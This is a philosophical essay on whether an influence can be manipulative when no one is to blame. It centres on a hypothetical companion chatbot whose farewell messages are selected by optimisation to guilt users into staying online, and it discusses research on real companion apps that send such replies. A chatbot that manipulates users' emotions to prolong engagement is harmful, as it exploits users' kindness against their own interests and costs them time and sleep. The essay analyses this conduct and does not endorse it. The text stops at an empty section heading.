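# Manipulative influence without a blameworthy manipulator

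## Calling an influence manipulative and blaming someone for it

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which influences people by offering reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. People who call an influence manipulative are normally criticising it, and usually blaming someone for it as well. These are separate judgements, and in some cases the criticism seems right even though there is nobody to blame.

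Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot, which talks with users as a friend or partner would. The engineers want users to stay longer, so they write a second program to choose the chatbot's replies when users say goodbye. It generates many farewells, sends them out at random, records how long each user stays, discards the wordings after which users leave, and generates variants of the rest. After some months, most of the surviving messages appeal to guilt by saying that the chatbot will be lonely or that the user is leaving so soon. A user who meant to go to bed at eleven is still reassuring the chatbot at half past. Nobody at the company intended to make users feel guilty, and nobody has noticed that the messages do this. The second program stores a number of minutes beside each wording and contains nothing that represents guilt or loneliness. Suppose too that the engineers took every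 reasonable precaution.

If a copywriter had written the same messages to make users feel guilty, most people would call them manipulative and blame the copywriter. In the company's case, the words, the user's feelings and the lost half hour are the same. If the company's messages are not manipulative, then of two users who read the same words and stayed for the same reasons, one was manipulated and the other was not, and neither could tell this from the conversation. If they are manipulative, it is hard to say who did the manipulating. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, describe this difficulty for online influence in general. Iago, who tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, has motives we can understand and condemn once they come to light. But people who learn that a video feed has steered them tend to feel confused, powerless or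 merely tired, and it is unclear whether it even makes sense to ask who manipulated them.

Some companion apps do send farewells of this kind. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that the user's leaving would hurt the chatbot.

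The researchers then tested such replies on people who had just said goodbye to a chatbot built for the experiment. Participants stayed for 16 seconds on average after a neutral farewell from the chatbot, and for 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Curiosity and anger, depending on the tactic, explained the extra engagement from the manipulative messages, but reported guilt did not. The researchers had doubted that people would feel very guilty after knowing the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. Which emotion kept users there would make no difference in the imagined company, because the selecting program records only that they stay, not what they feel.

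De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) produced the real messages, and whether the designers know how common they are. Even so, De Freitas said of the chatbot in an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), "It doesn't want you to leave." In ordinary speech, people attribute such messages to an agent with desires before anyone has established that there is one.

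### What the word covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgement. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that covers them all. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs the target's reasoning, but nagging happens openly and leaves its target able to think. Others define it as trickery, which leads the target into a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation, but this definition leaves out peer pressure that involves no deceit. A third group points to pressure that falls short of coercion, though most of its members offer this as one form of manipulation among several. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will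 fit. Most of these accounts can easily classify the effect of the guilt-inducing farewell, which makes leaving unpleasant and produces misplaced guilt, assuming that a chatbot suffers nothing when a user logs off. But many of the proposed definitions also contain a word such as "intentional", "deliberately" or "attempt", which makes the farewell harder to classify.

The noun "manipulation" is also ambiguous. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking the observation that words ending in "-ion" can name either a process or its result, as "translation" can mean the work of translating or the finished text. "Manipulation" can likewise mean the activity of manipulating or the condition of having been manipulated. The two usually occur together, but a guilt trip that leaves its target unmoved is manipulative behaviour that produces no manipulated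 behaviour. Much of what is at issue in the farewell case is whether there can be manipulated behaviour without manipulative behaviour.

Most of the philosophical literature, as Klenk observes, concerns the activity of manipulating. Accounts of this activity cover the manipulator in detail but include very little about the person who ends up believing, feeling or doing something as a result. Buying a television or falling in love looks much the same whether or not manipulation caused it, so to tell whether someone was manipulated, we have to ask how their conduct came about. For the farewell program, this means examining both what the program or the company did and what happened to the user who is still typing at half past eleven.

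### Four questions

Disputes about such cases often run together four questions:

1. *Is the influence manipulative?* This asks what kind of influence it is, and leaves open whether anyone intended it.
2. *Is it bad?* An influence may be bad in its effects, or bad in itself, or bad in one respect and good on the whole.
3. *Is the target wronged?* A person is wronged when she does not get what she was owed, so that she has a complaint of her own.
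4. *Is anyone to blame?* To blame an agent is to hold the agent at fault for what it did, which requires that it had no adequate excuse.

An influence can be manipulative without being bad on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Many philosophers would call this *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong in one respect although other considerations may outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator should have used an honest method if one had been available, but the lives saved justify what he did. Misdirection in a game may not be wrong even in one respect. Jongepier and Klenk credit Allen Wood with a further reason not to build wrongness into the definition of manipulation. "It manipulates people" is an informative answer to the question of what is wrong with social media, but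 it would be far less informative if "manipulates" already meant "influences wrongly".

A person can also be harmed without being wronged. If a sad song happens to come on the radio and spoils her evening, she has suffered a small harm but has no complaint against anyone. She can also have a complaint against someone who doesn't deserve blame. If a stranger takes her coat because it looks exactly like his own, he owes her the coat and perhaps an apology, even though anyone might have made the same mistake.

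The description of the farewell case settles only the last of the four questions, because by stipulation the engineers did everything one could ask of them. The influence is plausibly bad, since the user lost sleep over it. Whether it is manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation, and whether she has a complaint depends partly on whether a person can be wronged without an agent who wrongs her.

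### Excuses, justifications and blameless wrongdoing

A person accused of doing something bad can defend himself with a justification or an excuse. If he offers a justification, he accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad. If he offers an excuse, he admits that what happened was bad but denies full responsibility for it. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, gives the example of someone who drops a tea-tray. Saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, and that dropping the tray was the sensible thing to do, is a justification. Saying that there was a wasp is an excuse. Austin adds that few excuses clear a person completely. Someone who breaks a dish and pleads clumsiness, for example, still faces a charge, though a milder one.

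The boundary between justification and excuse is not always sharp. Baron remarks in *Excuses, Excuses* that both defences exculpate, unlike diplomatic immunity, and that theorists have struggled to agree on how they differ. The difference is clear enough with the farewell messages. The company would be offering a justification if it argued that its users are lonely and better off staying. If the engineers said that they had no way of knowing what the program would select, that would be an excuse, and the messages would still be open to criticism.

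Moral philosophers call an act *blameless wrongdoing* when it is wrong but the agent has a full excuse. A typical example is a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial. On the more common view, she acted wrongly but should not be blamed. Philosophers who tie wrongness to the agent's evidence say she did nothing wrong.

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon gives a theoretical reason for keeping wrongness and blame apart. He compares tactical bombing with a terrorist campaign that kills the same number of noncombatants. The two seem to differ morally in an important way because of what the bombers are aiming at, which suggests that an act's permissibility depends on the agent's reasons. Scanlon replies that this impression comes from confusing two kinds of assessment. According to Grover's review of the book, he argues that permissibility rarely depends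 on the agent's reasons, but that the act's meaning does. Its meaning is roughly what the agent's willingness to act for those reasons signifies to other people, and blame responds to that meaning.

On this view, it could be impermissible to use guilt to keep a lonely person in a conversation, whatever the sender's reasons, even if the user has nothing to resent in these engineers' reasons. But Scanlon allows for exceptions, and someone who thinks manipulation requires an aim can reply that manipulation is one of these exceptions. The argument is also about what agents may do, so it does not cover a message that no agent chose.

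In 1996, Gary Watson drew a related distinction between two "faces" of responsibility. As Levy explains it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is *attributable* to a person when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is *accountable* for it when others can fairly sanction her for it. A nine-year-old's spiteful joke may reveal what he cares about, though it would be unfair to punish him as one would an adult. Some philosophers doubt that these are two separate concepts. If they are, the engineers are responsible in neither sense, because the guilt-inducing messages express nobody's values and it would be unfair to sanction people who took every reasonable precaution.

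### Children and people with personality disorders

Some familiar cases can show that a person can be manipulative without being blameworthy. The farewell case can't show this by itself, because it is imaginary and its verdict is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that children sometimes act in ways that look plainly manipulative when they are too young to have the complicated intentions that some theories require. A four-year-old who keeps sobbing that her father doesn't love her until he hands back the tablet has guilt-tripped him. The entry makes the same point about adults whose manipulativeness has become habitual or part of their personality. Clinicians often describe borderline and antisocial personality disorder in these terms, and Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing whom the entry quotes, calls the manipulative behaviour of some patients "a part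 of the very disorder itself".

Children and people with a disorder may deserve less blame for what they do, but it would be odd to conclude that they cannot act manipulatively. A father who decides that his daughter is too young to blame for a manipulative act has no reason to stop calling it manipulative.

Bowers's remarks on prisoners suggest a different defence. He writes that manipulation can be "a low-key way of fighting back" against a system that has deprived the prisoner of normal freedom. This is closer to a justification than an excuse, because it presents the manipulation as a reasonable response to the prisoner's situation rather than a result of impaired control. Small children are therefore the clearest example of manipulation without blame, because they have an excuse and usually no justification.

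It is more natural to say that the child manipulates her father and is not to blame than to deny that she manipulates him. Her sobbing plays on his guilt and gets her what she wants, and she lacks only a sophistication that matters mainly to how harshly one should judge her. The argument does rest on how people use the word "manipulative", and a theorist could insist that they use it loosely when they talk about children.

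It does not follow that manipulation can occur without an aim. The four-year-old cries at her father to get the tablet. She would count as having an aim even on the stricter views, rejected by Marcia Baron and Kate Manne, that require a manipulator to be conscious of what she intends. Nor does it follow that manipulation can occur without an agent. The child and the patient are both agents. Only an agent can have an excuse, and the selecting program is not the kind of thing that could need one.

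### Five views of manipulative influence

Philosophers have given five kinds of answer to what makes an influence manipulative, and they disagree about the farewell program. *Aim accounts* require the influencer to have an aim or motive, conscious or not, so the verdict depends largely on whether the company's wish to keep its users is the right sort of aim. *Influence accounts* define manipulation by how the influence affects the target's reasoning, regardless of where the message came from. Other philosophers add a *selection condition*, which requires the influencing behaviour to occur partly because it tends to have that influence. The guilt-inducing farewells meet this condition. On Klenk's *injustice account*, the target's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. *Structural accounts* locate manipulation in institutions or in effects on whole groups,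 so it can be present even if no single exchange between a user and a chatbot is manipulative.

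## The view that manipulation requires an aim

Philosophers who hold an aim account disagree about what the aim must be and how aware of it manipulators must be. Some allow that a manipulator may deserve little blame. But they all require the influencer to want something, and the program that selects the farewells has no desires.

### Why an aim seems to matter

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that using an influence on purpose can be objectionable even when some influence of that sort is unavoidable. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't make what Jones did acceptable. The entry uses the example to question an argument about nudges, which are subtle changes to the way people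 encounter a choice, intended to help them choose better. Some defenders of nudges argue that because a surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, deliberately picking the more persuasive description isn't manipulative.

This only partly supports the aim account. An accidental bump is still a bump, so Jones's aim makes his act worse without making it a different kind of act. A better example comes from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short public article by the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson. Someone triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, yet the other person has not manipulated him. The natural explanation is that this person wasn't trying to get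 Daniel to do anything. Pepp and her co-authors think a definition without an aim requirement can be revised to exclude such cases, but an aim account excludes them from the start.

An aim also seems to matter to the person being influenced. If Othello had found his wife's handkerchief by chance and drawn the same conclusion, he would have been unlucky and too quick to suspect her. Because Iago arranged it, Othello is also acting out another man's plan. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) identifies a family of views in the free will debate based on a similar idea, that being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. Those views usually concern much more drastic interventions, such as reprogramming someone's values, but the idea applies to ordinary manipulation too. The user who stays up reassuring a chatbot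 loses half an hour whether or not anyone planned it. If a copywriter did plan it, the user can also object that somebody was steering her.

### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to adjusting levers inside a person. The three levers control belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Our strongest desire should be for what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw our attention to what matters in it. Noggle defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone away from these settings.

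The definition covers tactics that involve no lies. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He is trying to use her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should. He isn't trying to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he wants to eat. A guilt-inducing farewell has much the same effect, because it gives the chatbot's supposed loneliness too much weight in the user's decision.

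For Noggle, however, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person, not on the effect. People can use the same technique for opposite purposes, so no list of manipulative techniques could capture the difference. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what the patient thinks she has reason to do is providing therapy. In a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, his students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped toward the door. Noggle counts that as manipulation. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight isn't manipulating the listener, even if the description works by making the listener sad.

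Noggle also has to decide whose idea of the right settings counts. He sees little hope of an objective standard, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He considers the target's standard but prefers the influencer's, for two reasons. First, lying works this way, since a person who says what she believes is not lying even if she is wrong. Second, influencers know what they themselves think is appropriate, but they may not know what really is appropriate or what the target thinks is. Forbidding people to act manipulatively would make little sense if they couldn't tell when they were doing it.

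Some results of this definition are surprising. According to Noggle, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating his audience, although he may be doing something worse. Children who sulk often believe that their troubles are more important than other people's, and if so, they aren't manipulating anyone either. The four-year-old who sobs until her father returns the tablet has an aim, but she would be manipulating him only if she were trying to make him feel guiltier than she thinks he should. When the philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion, Noggle replied that the advertiser's sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, though he doubted that such advertisers exist.

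These results are hardest to accept when we consider the target. As with the two users who read the same farewell, if a cynic and a believer made identical advertisements, only the cynic's customers would have been manipulated on this view. This follows because Noggle explicitly takes acting manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as the basic notion and defines it by the actor's intention. That choice largely decides in advance whether there can be manipulation without a manipulator. He defends it mainly by arguing that it separates manipulation from sincere advice. This is a good reason to consider intentions when judging the influencer, but a weaker reason to think that what happened to the target depends on them.

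Noggle's definition is meant to explain why all manipulative actions are "morally blameworthy", yet he thinks that blaming people for them is usually a mistake. To know whether Smith is manipulating Jones into being angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what he expects his own words to do. We rarely know this much about strangers, and although we may know it about friends and family, there are usually better ways to respond to them than blame. Noggle therefore recommends teaching people to feel guilty about their own manipulative acts. His 2025 book instead defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

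### Aims that the manipulator does not recognise

Noggle's second reason for using the influencer's standard assumes that people can tell what they are trying to do. Marcia Baron and Kate Manne doubt this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron thinks someone manipulates another person if she aims to get that person to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. On this view, the manipulator need not intend to lead the other person astray or be aware of her own aim.

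Suppose that whenever a man needs a loan, he mentions to his sister how much he did for her during her illness. He wants the money, and he gives no thought to whether his past help is a reason for her to lend it. If she called him manipulative, he would be sincerely hurt. On Noggle's definition, he manipulates her only if he is trying to make her feel more indebted than he thinks she should. On Baron's account, his wish for the loan and his indifference to how he gets it are enough to make this manipulation.

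Both parts of Baron's condition are needed to make this plausible. Anyone who asks for a favour aims to get someone to do something, so the aim alone would make every request manipulative. Recklessness alone would cover someone who tells upsetting stories at dinner without wanting anything from the other guests. In an earlier paper, Baron described manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and for what ends a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is holding back when a person should step in, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. According to the encyclopedia entry, this description is too broad to serve as a definition. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop is also trying too hard to influence others, but he isn't manipulating anyone.

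Manne's example of unrecognised aims is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. As Manne tells the story, Joan seems to be manipulatively trying to make her relatives feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne thinks people can even behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to", as Neal does in her other case. A philosopher who requires a conscious aim can reply that Joan's relatives feel manipulated but are not. But it would be strange if whether Joan manipulated her relatives depended on how well she understood herself, when she would give the same presents for the same underlying reason either way.

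Cases like Joan's make it harder to say what an aim is. If she can't report her aim, observers have to infer it from her behaviour. They might notice that the presents become more lavish as the visits become rarer, and that a warm letter of thanks doesn't satisfy her. But the farewell program also adjusts its output in response to its results. A defender of the aim account can answer that Joan's behaviour comes from a wish for affection that also shapes the rest of her life, while the program only keeps a score for each wording. This difference is real, but the defender still has to explain why a wish that its owner can't detect should make an influence manipulative when a reliable tendency to produce the same effect does not.

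Baron's and Manne's accounts already allow that a manipulator may not be fully blameworthy. Joan seems less blameworthy than a relative who plans the same campaign of presents, and Neal less blameworthy still, if he is making an honest effort to stop. But recklessness is normally a fault. On Baron's account, something like immaturity or illness may excuse a manipulator's recklessness, but someone who takes proper care over how she influences others doesn't manipulate them.

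The company has an aim of the sort Baron describes, since the engineers want users to stay. If they had never checked which messages the program was selecting, they would arguably be reckless as well, and the company would be manipulating its users. But in the original case they took every reasonable precaution, so the company does not meet Baron's condition. The facts that would make the company a manipulator are therefore largely the same facts that would put it at fault.

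### Turning a person's agency against her

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account explains more fully why manipulation might require someone with aims. Renzo thinks that manipulation makes use of reason, rather than bypassing it as people often say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation of his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator does this by exploiting her ability to deliberate and act, so that her practical agency is, in Renzo's words, "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself".

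Renzo uses this to explain what is wrong with manipulation. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A thief who pushes someone aside to reach a till treats her as an obstacle, but a manipulator uses her deliberation as a means to carry out his plan. This holds even when he means well. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend wants what she wanted, but Renzo says he is still imposing on her the end of achieving her goal, when she was free to decide whether to pursue it.

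The farewell messages fit much of this description. The user stays because she responds to what looks like a reason, that someone will be lonely if she goes. Her kindness and her ability to act on it are intact, and together they keep her from going to bed. This serves an end that isn't hers, the company's goal of longer conversations. But no one intentionally uses her kindness for that end. The company has no plan that involves her feelings, and the program that finds the messages that work on her feelings has no ends.

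To say that the company manipulates the user through its program, Renzo would have to drop the word "intentionally" or apply it only to the general goal of keeping users. The engineers didn't know that their program was working through guilt, and people don't usually do something intentionally when they have no idea that they are doing it. Either change would weaken his explanation of what makes manipulation wrong, which depends on one person making another's deliberation part of a plan.

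### Manipulation as loose talk

Someone who holds an aim account can therefore say that the farewell program doesn't manipulate anyone, and that the company doesn't either if its engineers were careful. This doesn't mean people should stop calling the messages manipulative. We say that a satnav thinks we are on the wrong road, even though it has no thoughts. In their 2022 chapter "Manipulative Machines", Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson discuss, as their second option, the view that machines are not literally manipulative but that it is useful to class them with manipulators. Sven Nyholm similarly speaks of "manipulation-like" influences.

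The option preserves the difference between Iago and a sorting procedure, and it reserves the special complaint of having been used for cases in which somebody used someone. It also keeps the word "manipulative" useful in practice. Telling a user that the app sends manipulative farewells warns her quickly and accurately about how the messages will affect her, and a company that receives such a complaint knows what to look for. Under an aim account, people can still condemn the messages as harmful or demand that the company change them.

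But a company could then answer the charge of manipulation by saying that it is strictly false. Its critics would have to restate the charge as one about misplaced guilt and lost sleep. Loose talk can also mislead, because people who hear a word that normally implies a schemer are encouraged to look for one. The hardest problem is to explain why the loose use is apt. The program's messages must really resemble a copywriter's in some way, and the obvious resemblance is their effect on the user's feelings and decisions. If that is enough to justify warning users and changing the messages, the aim requirement seems to matter mainly for deciding whom to blame.

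A defender of the requirement can reply, as Renzo argues, that the aim adds a wrong of its own. The copywriter's target and the program's target have both been harmed, but only the copywriter's has also been used. This is the best reason to keep the requirement, but it is only a reason to think that manipulation is worse with an aim. There could still be a milder kind without one.

In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and her co-authors prefer to develop a view without an intention requirement, because the alternative may be to admit that we don't really know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. The encyclopedia entry suggests a compromise, on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from interacting with users in manipulative ways. Like Baron's account, this applies only when the company was careless.

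### Intention as one feature among several

Shlomo Cohen offers a way to give intention weight without making everything depend on it. In *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of his book on manipulation, Cohen (2025) lists the influences that an ordinary man meets or exerts before leaving the house. The man sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry himself out of bed. His toothpaste contains a white pigment that does nothing except suggest cleanliness. To get his daughter out of her pyjamas, he tells her that dressing faster than him will prove she is "truly a grown up", and on the stairs he smiles at his grumpy landlord more warmly than he feels.

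Cohen argues that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest examples, and he offers this account in place of a definition. The examples all fit a metaphor he calls "mechanification", in which one operates a person like a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that make the metaphor fit. The influencer may intend to operate the target in this way. The influence may get into the target's head, exploit a psychological vulnerability, lack transparency, have effects that the target doesn't want, or depart from what one would expect in the situation. No single feature is necessary, and most come in degrees.

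The farewell messages have several of these features. They work on the user's feelings and exploit her readiness to comfort someone who is lonely. She can see that the chatbot is asking her to stay, but not that a program chose the wording because it kept other people online. The messages keep her up later than she wanted. It is less clear that they are unexpected, since users of companion apps may be used to them. The metaphor of mechanification also fits almost literally, because the program treats a user as something that takes in a sentence and gives out a number of minutes. On Cohen's view, then, the messages could be fairly manipulative even if no one intended to operate the user in this way, though less manipulative than the copywriter's.

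Cohen, however, begins his first chapter by describing manipulations as a subset of actions aimed at influencing people in a direction the manipulator desires, and he calls this "more or less uncontroversial". That sounds like an aim requirement. The two claims are consistent if manipulation requires a general aim of influencing someone but not an intention to treat her as a mechanism. On this reading, Cohen's view, unlike Baron's, can include the careful company, because it wanted users to stay. It would still exclude a process with no one behind it, because the influence would serve nobody's aim.

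His view also separates manipulation from blame more completely than the others do. He thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, since much of it eases awkwardness between people. Cohen, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that it is not *pro tanto* wrong either, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. The drawback is that "manipulative" becomes a much weaker criticism. If smiling at a landlord can be manipulative, a user who learns that her chatbot's farewells are manipulative still has to ask what, if anything, is wrong with them.

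### How people judge wrongness and blame

Psychologists have studied how much people's moral judgements depend on what an agent intends. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, asked online volunteers to rate short stories in which someone might hurt another person. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether the hand gets burned. There were eight settings with eight versions each, and each participant read eight of the 64 stories. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

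Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained:

| Judgement | Agent believed the act would cause harm | Agent wanted to cause harm | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |

Judgements of wrongness thus depended almost entirely on the agent's state of mind, while judgements of blame also depended on what happened. In a second experiment, judgements of permissibility followed the same pattern as wrongness, and judgements of punishment followed the same pattern as blame.

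If calling an influence manipulative is like calling it wrong, these results give the aim account some support. But what the agent believed affected judgments of wrongness about three times as much as what the agent wanted. In Cushman's example, serving a guest a cake that I believe is poisoned is wrong even if I wish the guest no harm, while serving one that I hope but do not believe is poisoned seems not to be. So the results support a requirement about what the influencer foresees more strongly than one about what she is trying to achieve. The engineers foresaw nothing of the kind, and people who judged them the way Cushman's participants judged Jenny would probably not say they had acted very wrongly.

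The results fit less well with the philosophers' idea of blameless wrongdoing. When an agent neither expected nor wanted harm, the occurrence of harm raised ratings of blame more than ratings of wrongness. Participants were more willing to blame such an agent slightly than to say she had acted wrongly, which is almost the reverse of what most philosophers say about the nurse with the mislabelled vial.

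Later research suggests one reason for this. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that people who blame someone for an accident often suspect that the person could and should have been more careful. Cushman's story tells readers what Jenny believed, but not whether she had taken care to check it. The engineers did take care, so people who accepted this should blame them less. Some blame might remain, because bad outcomes also affect judgements directly, especially judgements about punishment. Blame of any kind also needs a target. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) observe that people blame "people, not physics", and look for an agent who caused the outcome before they blame anyone.

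Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, studied cases in which someone does something immoral under a constraint that a third party has created. They found that the third party's intentions alter moral judgements of the person who acts, by changing how observers understand the causes of the act. This fits the aim account's claim that being part of someone else's plan makes a difference. But the finding concerns responsibility for the act, and people could agree about that while disagreeing about whether an unplanned influence is manipulative.

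Ordinary reactions to the farewell messages are hard to use as evidence. Kupfer and colleagues describe research in which people attributed worse states of mind to an agent because the outcome was harmful, and experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people judged harmful side effects intentional but helpful ones unintentional. Someone who reads "Please don't leave, I need you!" and calls it manipulative may already have assumed that somebody wanted her to feel guilty. Her reaction would support the aim account if she withdrew the word on learning how the program chose the message, and the account's rivals if she kept the word and withdrew only the blame. Cushman's experiment can't show which she would do, because it involved human agents and its participants judged wrongness and blame, not manipulation.

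## The view that manipulation is a way of affecting someone's reasoning

On an influence account, whether the farewell messages are manipulative depends on what they do to a user's beliefs, feelings and decisions, so the question can be answered without interviewing the engineers. If two users read the same words and stay for the same reasons, either both were manipulated or neither was, even if a copywriter chose the words for one and a program chose them for the other.

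Pure versions of the view, which define manipulation only by its effect on reasoning, are rarer than one might expect. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", which mentions only an effect. But philosophers who describe the effect more fully often add an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse, and Moti Gorin describes a process that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Without the words "intentional" and "deliberately", these accounts would describe only what happened to the target, and the dispute is over whether that is enough for manipulation.

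### Falling short of an ideal

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as direct influence on someone's beliefs, desires or emotions that makes the person fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest or probably not in the present context. Her definition resembles Noggle's early picture of levers with ideal settings, but it doesn't require the influencer to be trying to move the levers the wrong way.

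To count as manipulative, the farewell must first work directly on what the user believes, wants or feels. It does, because it makes her feel guilty about leaving. ("Directly" presumably excludes people who change her mind by changing her situation, such as an employer who makes her want an early night by scheduling a breakfast meeting.) Her guilt must also fall short of the ideal for guilt, and it does if nobody is lonely when she logs off. Finally, guilt of this kind must typically or probably work against her interests. She loses half an hour's sleep, but the message could be manipulative even if she had nothing to get up for the next morning, because the definition covers what is typical.

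Under the definition, whether the user was manipulated depends partly on which emotion kept her there. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, it seems to have been curiosity or anger rather than guilt. A user who stays to hear a secret that the chatbot doesn't have is in a faulty state of mind. But one who stays to complain about being guilt-tripped may be angry for good reason, and if so, the message kept her in the conversation without manipulating her.

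Anyone who holds this view must also specify the ideals. Noggle (1996) used the influencer's own standard. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, says this choice avoids difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality. The program that selects the farewells has no standard, so an account that covers it can't avoid those debates. The farewell is an easy case, since most users would agree that software doesn't get lonely. A charity's letter that makes readers feel guilty about a distant famine is harder, because people who disagree about what they owe to strangers will disagree about whether the guilt is misplaced.

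Dropping the influencer's standard also has an advantage. A cynic and a believer who make identical advertisements now manipulate their customers equally, and Noggle's sincere racist manipulates his audience if the fears he stirs up are unfounded. But the definition may cover too much. Suppose a friend misreads a timetable and talks you into running for a train that doesn't exist, so you miss your bus. She has given you a false belief that was probably not in your interest, but most people wouldn't say that she manipulated you.

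### Influence by people and by circumstances

Allen Wood defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or subverts a person's rational decision-making. An influence circumvents someone's reasoning if it changes her behaviour without her thinking about it, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The user thinks about the chatbot's farewell before deciding to stay, so it doesn't circumvent her reasoning. But it does subvert her reasoning, because one of the things she considers, the chatbot's loneliness, is fictitious. Without the word "subverts", the definition would exclude most guilt trips and nagging.

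Wood holds that people can be manipulated by circumstances as well as by other people, because the effect on the target's choice is the same. This is easier to see with force. A flood can take away a hiker's choice of route as completely as a gunman can, although only the gunman has done anything wrong. Likewise, an appearance of loneliness that spoils the user's decision does so whether a copywriter or a selecting program produced it. Wood can therefore discuss advertising and markets in the same terms as personal dealings.

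This argument shows that the two influences have the same effect, but not that both should be called manipulation, because some words describe more than an effect on a person. For example, we can say that a flood killed someone, but not that it murdered them. An aim theorist will say that "manipulated" is like "murdered" in this respect.

Wood argues against moralised definitions, which make wrongness part of a term's meaning, as when "murder" is defined as wrongful homicide. He says moral argument should instead identify "objective facts about a situation" that give us reasons to condemn or approve, and he wants "manipulation" to refer to facts of that kind.

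On this view, people can decide whether influence was manipulative before they decide whether anyone is to blame. An investigator could find that the company's messages make users feel guilty for no good reason and keep them up late, and report that the messages are manipulative. Her report could be used as evidence in a separate inquiry into whether the engineers did anything wrong. On Baron's account, she would have to decide whether the engineers had been reckless before she could call the messages manipulative.

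The argument is strong against building blame into the definition but weaker against requiring an aim. Whether a copywriter wanted readers to feel guilty is as much a matter of fact as whether readers did feel guilty, and an investigator could establish it without condemning anyone. Wood's own definition involves evaluation, since reasoning can be subverted only if there is a better way for it to go. This isn't a problem for him because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a definition can mention something we have independent reason to dislike without making manipulation wrong by definition.

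### Inducing a mistake

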